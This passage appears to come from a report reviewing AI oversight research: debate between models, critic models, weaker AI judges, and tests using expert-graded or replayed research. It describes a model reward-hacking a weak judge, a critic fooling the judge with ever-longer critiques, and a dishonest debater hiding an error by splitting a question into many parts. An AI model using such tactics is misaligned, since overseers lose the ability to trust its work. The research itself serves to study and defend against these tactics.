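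Debate helped some AI judges and not others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. The AI judges may have had less to gain because they already knew many of the answers. Increasing a panel from three AI judges to seven didn't reliably help. In panels of identical models, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer. The opposite happened in panels of different models, which is another reason to choose judges that don't share errors.

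In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had one model solve coding problems and visual puzzles, another criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often just summarised the critique. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange.

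Elasky and colleagues suggest checking both conditions before using debate, which is good advice for code. For research proposals, however, the foundation would need proposals of known quality to test whether the critic is better than the judge, and it has very few. Elasky and colleagues say they haven't tested whether their findings carry over to fuzzy tasks.

Debate may be more valuable in training, where a model has time to learn what fools its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. The model's rewards kept rising after its answers started to get worse. When they also trained the model to criticise its own solutions in front of the judge, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

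The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when an automatic check supplied the reward. The critic closed about 45% of the gap, but that is only about two percentage points. Its more useful effect was that accuracy didn't fall after its peak, because on a fuzzy task a developer couldn't see the peak and wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but it may also stop a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. A serious objection to a five-year research programme could easily need more than 150 words.

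A dishonest debater might also hide an error where neither side can find it, for example by splitting a question into a hundred smaller ones and answering all but one correctly. Its opponent then knows the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which answer is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that the opponent give a probability that each answer is right instead of identifying the wrong one. The first debater then earns a reward only by correctly predicting whether a probability is too high or too low. The scheme still ends by comparing probabilities with human judgment, so it can't correct a mistake that people make consistently.

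### Testing the methods where someone knows the answer

To test whether splitting or debate improves fuzzy judgments, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are hard for non-experts but easy for experts to grade. For example, economists could assess plans for biology experiments with and without one of these AI methods, and biologists could grade their verdicts. If the method brought the economists close to the biologists' level, it might also help biologists with questions beyond their own ability.

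Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on website planning in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. A user with little technical knowledge had to get an AI to write a detailed list of requirements. Their method split the job into small choices, which the user made by picking or ranking options. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting list included 55.4% of the intended requirements, compared with 35.9% after an ordinary conversation.

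That headline figure overstates the method's advantage, because Google's coding tool reached 46.4% without asking the user anything. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method scored 61.8% and the corresponding coding tool 59.7%. A language model also simulated most of the users, and an AI judge did most of the scoring. The experiment shows that small choices can help people say what they want, which is easier than judging whether an expert's plan is right.

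Even a perfect test of non-experts couldn't expose a mistake that all the experts share, because the experts who grade the test would mark the mistake as correct.

Replaying finished research reduces reliance on expert opinion, because later results show which ideas worked. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving a model the notes, code and drafts from a project that finished after the model was trained, then comparing how well the model and people can continue it. Similarly, *ARE-bench* (2026) gives an AI agent a copy of a real researcher's files from partway through a project, including the failed attempts, and scores the agent's next step against a checklist.

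The copied files can lack things the researcher knew, such as what a colleague said over lunch. People still have to write the checklist, and the evaluator applying it may give credit for a claim that only sounds plausible. *ARE-bench* sensibly doesn't treat the researcher's own next step as the right answer, since a different step might have been better.

The foundation could replay its old programmes this way. It could show an AI judge the files from the end of the first year, ask whether to continue the funding, and compare the answer with what happened over the next four years. This would reveal whether the judge recommended stopping a programme that later succeeded. But if the judge recommended a direction that the researchers never tried, the files couldn't show whether the recommendation was right, and someone would have to do the research to find out.
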